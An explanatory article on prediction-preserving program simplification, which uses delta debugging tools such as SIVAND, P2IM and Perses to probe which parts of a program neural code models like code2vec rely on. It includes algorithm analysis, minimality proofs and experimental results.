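# Program simplification as a probe of what neural code models rely on, and its limits

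## What is prediction-preserving program simplification?

Prediction-preserving program simplification is a way of investigating code models. These are neural networks that take source code as input and predict something about it or generate text or code from it. An algorithm repeatedly deletes parts of a program, keeping a deletion only if the model's prediction stays the same. Researchers then inspect the reduced program for clues to what the model relied on. The technique comes from software testing, where engineers use it to shrink inputs that crash a program. Researchers began applying it to code models in 2020 and 2021.

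A short Android method shows how it works. Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour (2021), in *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program Simplification*, gave the following code to code2vec, a model that predicts the name of a Java method from its body:

```
@Override
public void onCreate(Bundle savedInstanceState){
  super.onCreate(savedInstanceState);
  setContentView(R.layout.fragmentdetails);
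}
```

The model predicted `onCreate`, which is correct. The researchers' tool, SIVAND, then deleted characters for as long as the prediction stayed `onCreate`, and stopped here:

```
d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}
```

Code2vec's preprocessing replaces the declared name `onCreate` in the header with the placeholder METHOD_NAME, so the model can't read the answer there. Extractor output that the user lyriccoder posted on GitHub shows this replacement. The obvious remaining clue is the call to another method of the same name.

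A programmer could justify the name in several ways. The call `super.onCreate` runs the parent class's version of a method, and such calls usually sit inside a method that overrides it. The names `savedInstanceState` and `setContentView` suggest Android, where `onCreate` sets up a screen. SIVAND removed nearly all of these clues and the prediction stayed the same. Rabin and colleagues more or less conclude that code2vec does not use clues about inheritance or Android and just copies a name from the body. They call this a shortcut, meaning a pattern that predicts the label in the dataset but is not what the task's designers wanted to test.

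But other explanations fit the same result. The full method may contain several pieces of evidence, each enough on its own for the prediction. SIVAND would then delete all but one, and which one remains might depend more on the order of the deletions than on how the network handled the whole method. The reduced line is also unlike any code in an ordinary Java project, so the model's output on it may be a poor guide to how the model behaves on normal code.

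The recorded scores also give some reason for caution. Code2vec assigned `onCreate` a probability of 1.0 at the start and still 0.99 after `super` had shrunk to `s`. Deleting the last four letters of `setContentView` lowered the probability from 0.98 to 0.62. It later dropped to 0.46, rose to 0.86 and ended at 0.79. So the remains of the Android call did affect the output, though perhaps only because the code was becoming more irregular, which is how Rabin and colleagues explain the late losses. These changes did not affect SIVAND's reduction, because `onCreate` stayed the top prediction throughout. In one place the researchers state their finding more carefully, saying that even if the model detected the Android features, they were not necessary for its prediction. The deletions support that claim, but not the further claim that the model did not *use* those features.

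### The tasks and the models

Method naming is one of three tasks on which researchers have tried reduction. It is convenient because programmers have already written the labels: Alon, Zilberstein and colleagues (2018), in *code2vec*, trained their model on a dataset of 14 million methods. A small case appears in *Towards Demystifying Dimensions of Source Code Embeddings* (2020), where code2vec receives a method with the uninformative name `f` and predicts `swap` with a probability of 95.47%:

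```
void f(int a, int b) {
  int temp = a;
  a = b;
  b = temp;
}
```

In the variable-misuse task, a function may contain a bug where the programmer used the wrong variable, as happens when someone copies a line and forgets to adapt it. The model must identify the wrong variable and a place where the right one occurs, or classify the function as having no such bug.

Vulnerability detection is the task of deciding whether code contains a security flaw. *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (Suneja, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) gives a snippet that reserves an array of 55 characters and then writes to position 93. This is a buffer overflow, a write past the end of the memory that the program set aside.

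All these models start from one of a few representations of code. A token is the smallest unit that a programming language's lexer recognises, such as a name, a keyword or a bracket. The statement `a = b;` has four tokens. Language models split text into their own, often smaller, tokens. A syntax tree represents the program's grammatical structure. In the tree for `a = b;`, the assignment node has two leaves, one for each variable.

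Code2vec works on paths through this tree, such as the one from `a` up to the assignment node and down to `b`. It turns each path, together with the tokens at its two ends, into a vector, and then takes a weighted average of the vectors. The weights come from an attention mechanism, a part of the network that learns how much each path should count. Code2vec then compares the average with a stored vector for each name in its vocabulary. The related model code2seq also starts from paths, but it encodes each one node by node and generates the name piece by piece, for instance `on` and then `Create`.

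Other models take the tokens as a sequence. A recurrent network processes them in order and updates a working memory at each step. A Transformer repeatedly refines its representation of each token by combining it with those of all the other tokens. CodeBERT is a Transformer that its developers first trained on a large collection of code and English text, so that others could adapt it to a particular task. A graph network treats the program as a set of nodes that exchange information along edges. The edges may come from the syntax tree, the flow of data between variables or the order in which statements can run. Suneja and colleagues also test a convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, which processes the code somewhat like a picture.

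The model limits what the reducer (the algorithm that proposes deletions) can remove. Code2vec and code2seq need code that a parser can turn into a tree, so the reducer has to leave some brackets and keywords in place. The recurrent network and the Transformer that Rabin and colleagues tested accept any sequence of tokens, even one that doesn't parse.

### From crashing browsers to predictions

Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* describes the problem that reduction originally solved. In July 1999, the bug database for the Mozilla web browser listed more than 370 open reports that nobody had yet simplified. Simplifying a report meant cutting it down to a test case in which every part was needed to reproduce the failure. Netscape's product manager called for volunteers to help with the backlog.

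One input was an 896-line web page that crashed the browser when printed. Delta debugging, which tries to delete large chunks first and then smaller ones, automatically cut the page to a single tag, `<SELECT>`. *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) is the journal version of this work.

Delta debugging doesn't depend on knowledge of browsers because it uses an oracle, a yes-or-no test, to decide whether to accept a smaller input. For the web page, the test was whether Mozilla still crashed. Suneja and colleagues at IBM Research replaced the browser with a vulnerability detector and the web page with a vulnerable program. Rabin and colleagues made the same substitution for method naming and variable misuse. The two groups seem to have worked independently, and each mentions the other's paper as a parallel effort.

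If $M$ is the model, $p$ the original program and $q$ a smaller candidate, the basic oracle accepts $q$ exactly when

$$M(q) = M(p).$$

Researchers can add conditions beyond preserving the prediction. If the model requires a syntax tree, SIVAND rejects candidates that do not parse. Suneja and colleagues require that the candidate compile and that the deletions introduce no new vulnerability.

A simplified input that preserves a prediction has a different use from one that preserves a crash. A browser engineer who receives `<SELECT>` has an input that triggers a fault they can repair, even if the tag crashes the browser in a different way than the full page did. Someone studying a code model usually wants to explain the prediction on the *full* program, so a fragment that produces the same output in a different way is misleading.

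### Sufficient and necessary code

A fragment $f$ of a program $p$ is sufficient if the model $M$, given $f$ alone, makes the same prediction as it does for $p$ ($M(f) = M(p)$). It is necessary if removing it from $p$ changes the prediction ($M(p \setminus f) \neq M(p)$).

Wang, Wang and Wang (2021), in *WheaCha*, illustrate both with a method that a graph network correctly names `addItem`. Without its range check, its notification and its log message, the method looks like this:

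```
void f(int position) {
  List<Obj> mItems = retQueue();
  ...
  mItems.add(position, genItem());
  ...
}
```

When the researchers gave the network only `mItems.add();`, it still predicted `addItem`, so the call is sufficient for that prediction. When they removed the call and kept the rest of the method, the network predicted `retQueue` instead, so the call is also necessary.

The basic oracle checks only the first property, so every reduced program is sufficient by construction, but the procedure does not establish that any part of it is necessary. Whether sufficiency is enough for an explanation is disputed. In the `onCreate` example, the steps that Rabin and colleagues print remove the code around the inner `onCreate` call, but none removes that call from the otherwise intact method to see what code2vec would then predict.

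### Reduction and attribution scores

Most methods for explaining a neural network's prediction are attribution methods, which score the importance of each part of the input rather than deleting code until little remains. For models with an attention mechanism, one can use the attention weights as scores. Gradients measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each input value, but they can be close to zero even for an important input. Integrated Gradients addresses this by adding up the gradients along a path from a neutral starting input to the real one. SHAP estimates how much a token changes the output, on average, when added to different subsets of the other tokens.

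The result in each case is a ranking, and Wang and colleagues object that a ranking has no natural cut-off. In the `addItem` example, Integrated Gradients gives its highest score, 0.13, to `List`, followed by `position` at 0.081 and `log` at 0.073, but these scores don't determine how low a score must be for a token to count as irrelevant. None of the five highest-scoring tokens belongs to the call `mItems.add()`. Wang and colleagues count this against Integrated Gradients, but the comparison assumes that their own definition, based on sufficiency and necessity, picks out the right tokens.

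A reduced program has a definite boundary because each token is either in it or not, but it doesn't show how much each token affected the prediction. A token that raised the probability from 0.6 to 0.98 is removed just like one that had no effect, provided the top prediction stays the same. Reduction also tests whether the model can make the same prediction with all the other tokens removed at once, which attribution scores normally don't show.

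Gradients and attention weights require access to the model's internals, whereas a reducer only has to submit programs and look at the predictions, so it also works on proprietary models. SHAP can work from outside the model too. Where gradient methods are available, they need much less computation, because one forward and one backward pass can score all tokens, while a reducer has to query the model for one candidate after another.

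Rabin and colleagues measured how far attention and reduction agree. For each program, they selected about as many high-attention tokens as the reduced program contained and counted how many the two sets shared. The overlap averaged 64% for code2vec, 73% for code2seq and 86% for the Transformer. The 64% for code2vec is less impressive than it sounds, because its reduced programs kept more than a third of the original tokens on average, and a random selection of the same size would have overlapped by roughly a third. They call the agreement for code2vec poor in one part of the paper and large in another.

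### Simplifying code for people

When programmers talk of simplifying a program, by contrast, they mean making its code simpler without changing what the program does. One can check this, at least in part, by running the old and new versions on the same tests and comparing the outputs. *Towards Diverse Program Transformations for Program Simplification* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) studied such changes in 382 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code base) from 296 open-source projects. The developers wanted to clean up their code, make it more readable, reduce its complexity or make it easier to reuse.

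These developers mostly rewrote code instead of deleting it. Only about 16% of the pull requests removed unneeded code, while almost 40% simplified the control logic, for example by merging conditions that lead to the same action. The reduced `onCreate` method would fail any such standard, because it no longer sets up a screen and would not compile with `s` undefined.

A change that preserves a program's behaviour can still change a model's prediction. In an example from *WheaCha*, code2vec correctly names a method `factorial`. Swapping the operands of a multiplication doesn't change the method's result, but code2vec then predicts an unrelated name, with a higher probability than it had given `factorial`.

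## How does a reducer shrink a program without changing the prediction?

The oracle only accepts or rejects a candidate, so the reducer has to choose which candidates to submit. It can't try them all. Rabin and colleagues tested SIVAND on methods that average 76 tokens, and a program of that length has $2^{76}$ subsets of tokens. Deleting one token at a time is feasible but slow when most of a long input is irrelevant, so delta debugging starts with large chunks.

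### The ddmin algorithm

SIVAND and P2IM (Suneja and colleagues' tool) both use ddmin, the form of delta debugging that Zeller and Hildebrandt published in 2002. In the version below, a program "passes" if the oracle accepts it.

```
ddmin(program, n):                      # start with n = 2
  if program has one token: return program
  split program into n chunks of about equal size
  if some chunk passes on its own:
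      return ddmin(that chunk, 2)
  if program passes without some chunk:
      return ddmin(program without that chunk, max(n - 1, 2))
  if n < number of tokens in program:
      return ddmin(program, min(2n, number of tokens in program))
  return program
```

The algorithm first tries the larger reduction, keeping one chunk and deleting the rest. If no single chunk preserves the prediction, it tries deleting one chunk and keeping the rest. After a successful deletion, the number of chunks falls by one so that their size stays about the same. If no deletion works either, the algorithm halves the chunk size.

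Suppose a program has eight tokens, t1 to t8, and the prediction stays the same only if t3 and t6 are both present. ddmin tries the chunks from left to right, as follows.

| Round | Program | Chunks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | t1 to t8 | t1 t2 t3 t4 / t5 t6 t7 t8 | Neither half contains both t3 and t6. Go to 4 chunks. |
| 2 | t1 to t8 | t1 t2 / t3 t4 / t5 t6 / t7 t8 | No chunk passes on its own. Deleting t1 t2 works. |
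| 3 | t3 to t8 | t3 t4 / t5 t6 / t7 t8 | No chunk passes. Deleting t3 t4 or t5 t6 fails, but deleting t7 t8 works. |
| 4 | t3 t4 t5 t6 | t3 t4 / t5 t6 | Neither half passes. Go to 4 chunks. |
| 5 | t3 t4 t5 t6 | t3 / t4 / t5 / t6 | No token passes on its own. Deleting t3 fails, but deleting t4 works. |
| 6 | t3 t5 t6 | t3 / t5 / t6 | No token passes. Deleting t3 fails, but deleting t5 works. |
| 7 | t3 t6 | t3 / t6 | Neither passes, and the chunks are already single tokens. Stop. |

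The result is {t3, t6}. A literal implementation of the pseudocode would query the oracle 34 times here, but only 16 of these queries test distinct programs. In round 4, for instance, ddmin has already tested both halves. An implementation can avoid the repeats by storing earlier answers, as the R function *ddmin* does.

The search is much shorter when one small piece of the program is enough to preserve the prediction. Zeller and Hildebrandt give an eight-element example in which only the seventh element matters, and the reducer finds it in five tests, more or less by binary search. The eight-token run takes longer because its two necessary tokens lie in different halves, so the first split removes nothing.

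### What 1-minimality guarantees

A reduced program can be minimal in several senses. Zeller and Hildebrandt call a passing program a global minimum if no smaller subset of the original passes, and a local minimum if no proper subset of the reduced program itself passes. Both are impractical to check with the oracle alone, since even a reduced program of 20 tokens has more than a million subsets. Checking 1-minimality for that program takes only 20 tests, each with a different token removed.

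Being 1-minimal is a much weaker property than being the smallest program that keeps the prediction. Suppose a program has four tokens, and only the full program and {t1, t3} keep the prediction. ddmin first tests {t1, t2} and {t3, t4}, and both fail. It then tests each single token and each program with one token missing, and these fail too, so it returns all four tokens. This result is 1-minimal, even though {t1, t3} is half its size and also keeps the prediction. To reach {t1, t3}, ddmin would have to delete t2 and t4 together, but they are never in the same chunk.

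Real inputs can show the same problem on a much larger scale. Kumbhakern and Gopinath (2026), in *AutoDiDact*, reduced a 95.4 KiB program that crashes an old version of the GCC compiler. A close variant of ddmin that deletes bytes made 232,803 oracle calls and stopped at 45,061 bytes, not counting whitespace, because no single byte could be removed. Their own reducer reduced the program to 151 bytes.

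A reduced program may not be the smallest one. The ddmin algorithm can only establish that deleting any one character would break the syntax or change the prediction, and there may be a shorter program that it never tried. Rabin and colleagues describe `d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}` as the smallest possible version of the Android method that still parses and keeps the prediction, but the algorithm doesn't establish this.

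### Does ddmin need a monotone model?

An oracle is monotone if adding code to a passing fragment never makes it fail. The oracle in the four-token example is not monotone, because {t1, t3} passes and {t1, t2, t3} does not. Neural networks are not guaranteed to be monotone either, and Wang and colleagues argue that delta debugging is therefore a poor fit for them. They take the monotonicity requirement from a 1999 paper by Zeller, and write that delta debugging loses 1-minimality when the model is not monotone.

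As a claim about single tokens, this is mistaken. The 2002 version of ddmin has two preconditions, neither of which is monotonicity: the full input must pass the oracle and the empty input must fail it. (In Zeller and Hildebrandt's own vocabulary it is the other way round, since for them a test "fails" when it reproduces the crash.) One can see from the pseudocode why this is enough. If ddmin returns a program $c$ of two or more tokens, it has reached the last line, so $n$ equals the number of tokens and every chunk is a single token. It has also just tested $c$ without each chunk and found that

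$$\text{oracle}(c \setminus \{t\}) = \text{no} \quad \text{for every token } t \text{ in } c.$$

That is the definition of 1-minimality. The argument doesn't depend on the oracle's results for any other program. It assumes only that the oracle returns the same result when run twice on the same program. If $c$ is a single token, 1-minimality follows from the precondition about the empty input.

That precondition is less safe to assume for code models than for crashes, since a model usually predicts something even for a nearly empty program. In the variable-misuse task, SIVAND has to keep every occurrence of a variable because the model can point to any of them. On some programs it deleted everything else, which means that the "empty" input, the program without any of its deletable tokens, passes. A reducer that stopped at one deletable token would miss this unless it also tested the program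 without that token.

Wang and colleagues illustrate their objection with the `addItem` method, but the example supports a different conclusion from theirs. They use delta debugging to look for code that is both sufficient and necessary for the prediction. It stops at a fragment of five units, `size`, `return`, `mItems`, `add` and `position`, although `mItems.add()` alone would be enough. Their record of the last round lists ten failed tests, five on a single unit and five on the fragment with one unit removed. The fragment is therefore 1-minimal in these units, but it isn't the smallest. To reach `mItems.add()`, the reducer would have had to delete the other three units at once.

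They are right that monotonicity would have prevented this. With a monotone oracle, every 1-minimal program is also a local minimum. If a smaller subset passed, adding back all but one of the missing tokens would give a program that also passes, which contradicts 1-minimality. But even a monotone oracle doesn't guarantee the global minimum. Suppose a program of four tokens passes whenever it contains t4, and also whenever it contains both t1 and t2. The first chunk that ddmin tests is {t1, t2}, which passes, and ddmin can't remove either token after that. It returns both tokens, even though t4 alone would pass.

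### A gap in the P2IM listing

The guarantee also depends on a cap on the number of chunks, $n$. When all tests in a round fail, ddmin doubles $n$, up to the number of tokens, so it always tries single tokens before it stops. SIVAND's published listing has this cap, but the one Suneja and colleagues print for P2IM doubles $n$ without it and returns the current program as soon as $n$ exceeds the number of tokens.

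The algorithm in the listing can stop before it has tried removing each token on its own. Suppose a program has three tokens and the prediction survives as long as t1 and t3 are both present. The algorithm splits the program into a chunk of one token and a chunk of two, and neither chunk preserves the prediction. It then doubles $n$ to 4, which is more than 3, so it returns the whole program without testing whether t2 can be removed. With six tokens, $n$ goes from 2 to 4, and the algorithm stops when the next doubling brings it to 8, although two of the four chunks in the last round still held two tokens each.

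So the listing doesn't guarantee 1-minimality, although Suneja and colleagues say its output is 1-minimal. At worst, it treats some neighbouring pairs of tokens as units, because it stops only when $2n$ exceeds the number of tokens, and by then no chunk can have more than two. P2IM also rejects code that doesn't compile, so deleting one token of such a pair would often fail anyway. Suneja and colleagues label the listing "simplified", so the program they ran may well have had the cap.

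### Parse and compile checks

Many candidates are not valid programs. For code2vec and code2seq, a candidate is valid if it parses, and SIVAND checks this before querying the model. The table shows how much work SIVAND does per program, on average, when it deletes tokens and the model's original prediction was correct. The first two models name methods, and the other two look for misused variables.

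| Model | Tokens in the original | Candidates | Valid | Accepted | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec | 76 | 351 | 37 | 34 | 106 |
| code2seq | 76 | 355 | 38 | 34 | 59 |
| Recurrent network | 82 | 237 | 44 | 31 | 3.7 |
| Transformer | 82 | 241 | 47 | 30 | 3.0 |

ddmin can need a number of tests that grows with the square of the program's length. For 76 tokens the square is 5,776, so about 350 candidates is cheap by comparison. Rabin and colleagues found that the running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of tokens that SIVAND eventually removed. Still, a thousand methods at 106 seconds each take more than a day, and some single methods took almost 12 minutes with code2vec.

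Most of the difference in time between the two tasks comes from how long each candidate takes to test. Dividing the times by the number of candidates gives about 0.3 seconds per candidate for code2vec and little more than 0.01 for the Transformer. For the method-naming models, SIVAND has to turn the tokens back into a program, parse it and run the model's preprocessing, whereas the variable-misuse models take any sequence of tokens. Reducing by characters takes even longer than reducing by tokens because there are many more possible deletions, so Rabin and colleagues ran it on only about 500 methods, half as many as with tokens.

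Of the 351 candidates for code2vec, about 314 failed because they didn't parse, and only about three parsed and changed the prediction. When ddmin stops, it has tried to delete each remaining token and failed, and a method reduced for code2vec still has perhaps two dozen tokens. Because only about three candidates in the whole run failed because of the model, on average at most about three of these tokens can remain because deleting them changed code2vec's prediction. The others remain because the program didn't parse when SIVAND deleted them one at a time. Some of them may also matter to the model, but the reduction hasn't tested that.

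P2IM's oracle is stricter, since a candidate must compile and a separate checker must find either the original vulnerability or no vulnerability in it. Suneja and colleagues concede that they could remove more tokens if candidates didn't have to compile, but they consider it unfair to give the model random code after training it on valid programs. They can also run conventional analysis tools on code that compiles.

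In one example, the reducer starts with a short program that has a possible buffer overflow in `buf[b]=1;`. Splitting it into two or four chunks gives no valid program. With eight chunks, the 13th candidate is the first to compile and keep the prediction, and it removes the useless statement `a+3;`. The 15th, 34th and 46th candidates also succeed. On functions from real GitHub projects, a reduction took 119 seconds on average and 884 at most.

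The compile check can also prevent reduction altogether. On Juliet, a collection of synthetic test programs, P2IM could not shrink 534 of the 3,775 vulnerable samples that the convolutional network had detected. Of these, 476 failed because they include Windows headers, which did not compile on the researchers' Linux machines. Compilation failures also accounted for all of the 13% of GitHub functions that P2IM could not shrink for this network. Such failures do not show that the model needs the whole function.

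### Deleting parts of the syntax tree

Because so many candidates fail to parse, one improvement is to propose only deletions that respect the grammar. In SIVAND's character-level reduction of `onCreate`, the statement `setContentView(s);` shrinks to `View(s);`, then to `(s);`, then to a semicolon before it disappears. A reducer that uses the syntax tree can try to delete the whole statement at once.

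Hierarchical delta debugging does this level by level. It starts near the root of the tree and runs delta debugging on the nodes of one level, where deleting a node also deletes everything below it. Then it moves down to the next level of the remaining tree. Perses, which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses the grammar more directly. It parses the program, visits each node and deletes the node with its subtree if the result is grammatical and the prediction stays the same. Because one deletion can make another possible, it goes over the tree repeatedly until it can delete nothing more.

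Perses stops when the program is 1-tree-minimal, meaning that deleting any single node and its subtree would make the program invalid or change the prediction. In 1-minimality, a single deletion removes one character or token instead. A subtree can hold many tokens, so Perses has ruled out some large deletions that ddmin may never have tried. But the program may still contain a character or token that could be deleted on its own.

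Kumbhakern and Gopinath have a small example that shows how much the unit matters. Imagine a compiler that crashes on any valid call to a function named `trace`, and that the following code sets it off:

```
int count = 0; if (count > 100) { trace(count); }
```

The oracle accepts a candidate if it compiles far enough to reach the crash. The researchers simulated this and ran their variant of ddmin with different units:

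- With bytes as units, it made 111 queries, of which 103 did not compile, often because the deletion had cut a name in half. The result was `int count=0; if(count){trace(count);}`.
- With tokens, it made 58 queries and ended with `int count=0; if(100){trace(count);}`. No single token of this can go.
- When the reducer also knew which brackets belong together, it could delete the `if` with its condition and then remove both braces in one query. It reached `int count=0; trace(count);` after 47 queries.

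Shortening `count` in both places at once took another 15 queries and gave `int t=0; trace(t);`. Deleting letters from only one occurrence would have left an undeclared variable.

Wang and colleagues' claim about monotonicity is correct if it is read as a claim about 1-tree-minimality. They write that their own method satisfies "1-minimality, or more precisely 1-tree-minimality", and that delta debugging no longer does. With a monotone oracle, a 1-minimal set of tokens is a local minimum, so deleting a whole subtree must also fail, and the program is 1-tree-minimal too. Without monotonicity, deleting a statement might succeed even though deleting any one of its tokens fails. Delta debugging on tokens can therefore lose 1-tree-minimality, but it keeps 1-minimality.

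### How much faster is syntax-guided reduction?

*Syntax-Guided Program Reduction for Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models* (Rabin, Hussain and Alipour, 2022) replaced ddmin in SIVAND with Perses. It compared the result, SIVAND-Perses, with token-level SIVAND on 350 Java methods, using code2vec and code2seq. The sample had 100 methods with frequent names, 100 with rare names, 100 with fewer than ten lines and 50 with around 100 lines.

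SIVAND-Perses removed about 20% more tokens than token-level SIVAND on average. The advantage was around 30% on large methods and only 5% on those with rare names. SIVAND-Perses finished in about 5 steps, while token-level SIVAND took around 20, or more than 50 on large methods. On large methods, SIVAND-Perses needed about 8 minutes instead of 17. In the other groups, both tools took less than two minutes, and SIVAND-Perses was about 30 seconds faster.

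The drop in step counts overstates the speedup. The counts probably include only successful reductions, not every candidate the tools tried, since token-level SIVAND tried about 350 candidates per method in the earlier experiments. A step of SIVAND-Perses may also involve several attempts, which would explain why a tenfold drop in steps on the large methods only halved the time.

The timing comparison also has problems. SIVAND-Perses loaded the model again at every step, whereas token-level SIVAND loaded it once, and Rabin and colleagues left out the loading time. That is reasonable for comparing the algorithms, but a user of the tool as it stood would have had to wait for the loading too. They also report that delta debugging sometimes got stuck when several subsets passed the oracle, so they added a timer that skipped to the next step. This was more likely a fault in the implementation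 than in ddmin, which can simply take the first subset that passes. The fault may have made token-level SIVAND look slower or less thorough than it should have been.

I would expect the direction of the result to hold regardless.<br>

Kumbhakern and Gopinath also found an advantage for hierarchical delta debugging. On 50 failing inputs for which a grammar was available, byte-level delta debugging produced outputs about nine times as large and needed about ten times as many oracle calls. The gap would be smaller for a token-level reducer, which doesn't split names.

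### Starting from small fragments

Wang and colleagues avoid the problem with non-monotone models by searching from small fragments to larger ones. Their tool splits a method into statements and tests each statement alone, then every pair, then every group of three, until it finds a fragment that is both sufficient and necessary. Because it tests all fragments of one size before moving to the next, the fragment it finds has the fewest possible statements, whether or not the model is monotone.

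The number of combinations grows quickly. A method with 20 statements has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. The search is practical because, in a preliminary study, three or fewer statements were almost always enough to keep the prediction.

A second stage then works inside the fragment. Trying every combination of tokens would take too much computation, so it deletes one node of the syntax tree at a time. If it can't delete a name, it tries replacing it with a word that wasn't in the model's training data, in case the prediction depends on having something in that position but not on that particular name. This stage guarantees only 1-tree-minimality, so the result may not have the fewest possible tokens.

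The two approaches are about equally fast. With code2vec, the bottom-up search took 14 to 20 seconds per method, depending on the dataset, and delta debugging with the same oracle took 18 to 26. With the graph network from the `addItem` example, delta debugging was faster on two of the three datasets.

### Reducers that infer the structure

More recent work on reduction has mostly come from software testing, where there may be no usable grammar for the input format. Some of it concerns probabilistic variants of delta debugging, which Zhang, Xu and colleagues analysed in a 2025 conference paper. *AutoDiDact* instead infers the input's structure from the oracle's outputs.

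The reducer first looks for a "neutral word", usually a space, that it can insert between units of the input but not inside them. In the `trace` example, `trace (count);` still crashes the compiler, but `tr ace(count);` does not. The places where the oracle accepts a space are therefore the boundaries between tokens. The reducer then looks for delimiters that belong together. Adding a second pair of parentheses around `count` preserves the crash, but adding only one parenthesis doesn't, which suggests that the two form a pair. Finally, the reducer builds a tree from these pairs and applies hierarchical delta debugging to the tree.

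Kumbhakern and Gopinath tested this on 125 inputs in 18 families of formats and found a neutral word in 75 of them, including all 74 text inputs. On these 75, the tool produced outputs 83% smaller than those of byte-level delta debugging and made 37% fewer oracle calls. Where a grammar was available, its outputs were about as small as those of hierarchical delta debugging, but it needed almost four times as many calls, mainly because it first had to learn the structure.

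None of these oracles was a neural model, and the results suggest that a code model would benefit less. A Java method of 76 tokens is usually under 1 KiB, and on inputs that small the tool made 79% more calls than byte-level delta debugging, for outputs 30% smaller. Just looking for the neutral word takes about 280 calls on a text input, nearly as many as SIVAND's whole search. Researchers who study code models also tend to have a lexer and a parser already, so they can get the same structure without inferring it. Inference might be worthwhile for long files, or for code in a dialect that the available parser can't handle. If the model accepts any sequence of tokens and the oracle has no parse check, the tool may not find any pairs of brackets, because leaving out one bracket need not change the prediction.

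## What did reduction find in method-naming and variable-misuse models?

Rabin and colleagues applied SIVAND to four models in 2021. Each was trained for only one task, as was common then, so the results describe the code models of that time.

The method-naming models, code2vec and code2seq, were trained on Java-Large, a dataset of about 16 million methods from 9,500 GitHub projects. The test methods came from 300 projects that the models hadn't seen in training. The variable-misuse models used Py150, which contains functions from 150,000 Python files. It includes each function once in its original form and up to three times with an artificial bug, for a total of about 2 million samples. The Transformer found both the wrong variable and a correct replacement in 66% of cases, and the recurrent network did so in 52%.

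Most experiments used programs for which the models had made correct predictions. The programs were 1,000 Java methods and 2,000 Python functions, half of which had a bug. Both models for a task received the same programs.

### How much code could SIVAND delete?

The table shows the share of tokens that SIVAND deleted before it stopped.

| Model | Mean | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec | 62.39% | 15.38% | 98.28% |
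| code2seq | 61.22% | 11.11% | 96.88% |
| Recurrent network | 93.61% | 29.41% | 100% |
| Transformer | 89.43% | 20.00% | 100% |

SIVAND keeps all variable names because the model has to be able to point to them, so the percentages in the last two rows count only the other tokens, such as keywords, operators and brackets.

The 93.61% figure means that the recurrent network could still make the same prediction from all the variable names, in their original order, plus about one in sixteen of the other tokens, which is more than 6% of the function. For the method-naming models, Rabin and colleagues had no practical way to work out which tokens the grammar requires, so those percentages seem to be shares of all tokens.

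Across all four models, SIVAND deleted an average of 62.9% of a correctly predicted program. The four means in the table average about 77%, so the lower figure is presumably a share of all tokens, including variable names. If so, the Python functions lost about 64% of all their tokens, hardly more than the Java methods did, and variable names make up roughly 30% of a function. Most of the apparent gap between the two tasks would then come from the difference in counting.

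The parse check also lowers the method-naming figures. When SIVAND deleted single characters instead of tokens, it removed another 10 to 20% of the characters, so token-level reduction had left more code than code2vec and code2seq needed.

The variable-misuse averages have a different problem, because half of those functions have no bug. For these, the oracle only checks that the model still predicts "no bug". A model might do that for almost any input without signs of a bug, in which case a large reduction is weak evidence of what the model based its prediction on.

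Larger programs generally lost a larger share of their tokens, perhaps because they contain more redundant code. Besides the variable names, the recurrent network needed only a few tokens, regardless of function length. The Transformer needed more in longer functions, though still only about 5% of the tokens SIVAND could delete. Rabin and colleagues connect this difference to the networks' designs, since a Transformer can more easily combine information from distant parts of a function, while the recurrent network relies mainly on the code near the bug. They add that needing less code is not a strength of the recurrent network.

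### Wrong predictions

SIVAND can also simplify a program while preserving a wrong prediction. Rabin and colleagues tested this on about 500 methods for each naming model. For each variable-misuse model, they used 1,000 buggy functions in which the model had chosen the right replacement but the wrong location. SIVAND deleted an average of 64.8% of each program, compared with 62.9% when the prediction was right.

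They conclude that the models base their predictions on small parts of the input whether or not the predictions are correct, so a user can't tell from the size of the reduced program that a prediction is wrong. But the two averages might be similar partly because the same tokens have to stay in both groups. If grammar and variable names account for most of what remains, a moderate difference in the evidence the models need would barely affect the averages.

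### Does confidence stay high?

Most predictions started with a probability of almost 100%. With code2vec and code2seq, and to a lesser extent with the Transformer, the probability was often still high when SIVAND stopped. Rabin and colleagues describe this as a tipping point. The last accepted program still gets a confident prediction, but the next deletion would let another answer overtake the original one, whose probability would then be below 50%. They infer that one or a few tokens separate a confident prediction from a wrong one.

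This inference has a gap for the method-naming models because SIVAND usually stops when the remaining deletions would all produce code that doesn't parse, as the candidate counts for code2vec showed. There is then no next step at which the probability could fall. The evidence for a tipping point is better for the Transformer, whose inputs were reduced without a parse check, but the effect was weaker there.

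They also write that the models' confidence remains "almost unchanged" when up to 90% of the tokens are removed. In a follow-up, *Study of Distractors in Neural Models of Code*, Rabin, Hussain and colleagues (2023) reduced random samples of 1,000 programs and recorded the probability after each accepted deletion. The table shows how many programs had at least one change of 0.1 or more, which they counted as noticeable.

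| Model | Noticeable rise | Noticeable fall | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec | 46% | 64% | 65% |
| code2seq | 45% | 73% | 75% |
| Recurrent network | 85% | 94% | 94% |
| Transformer | 80% | 95% | 96% |

With code2vec, some of these changes were larger than 0.7. In an example with code2seq, deleting `throw new` lowered the probability of the name `addMember` from 0.86 to 0.75. In another, deleting `otherCast` and the dot after it raised the probability of `equals` from 0.32 to 0.44.

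The model's confidence often changes considerably during a reduction, even if it is high at the end, and tokens that the reducer discards can matter to the model's output. But these measurements don't show how much those tokens mattered in the original program. Later steps start from code that has already lost much of its content, and a token may have more influence there than it had in the full program.

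### How much does the overlap with attention mean?

To interpret the overlaps between reduced programs and high-attention tokens (64% for code2vec, 73% for code2seq and 86% for the Transformer), one needs to know how much overlap chance would give. If a program has $n$ tokens and the reduced program has $k$ of them, a random choice of $k$ tokens includes each token of the reduced program with probability $k/n$. The expected overlap is therefore

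$$\frac{k}{n},$$

which is simply the share of the program that the reducer kept. That is about 38% for code2vec and 39% for code2seq. For the Transformer it is about 37%, if variable names make up 30% of the tokens.

All three models are well above this level, but the chance figures are probably too low. According to SIVAND's documentation (reproduced in the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms under *sivand*), the overlap counts syntax-tree nodes, not tokens. A Java method can't parse without certain nodes, such as the one for the method declaration, so a reducer can't delete them. If high-attention paths often run through these nodes, the overlap rises without any real agreement between attention and reduction.

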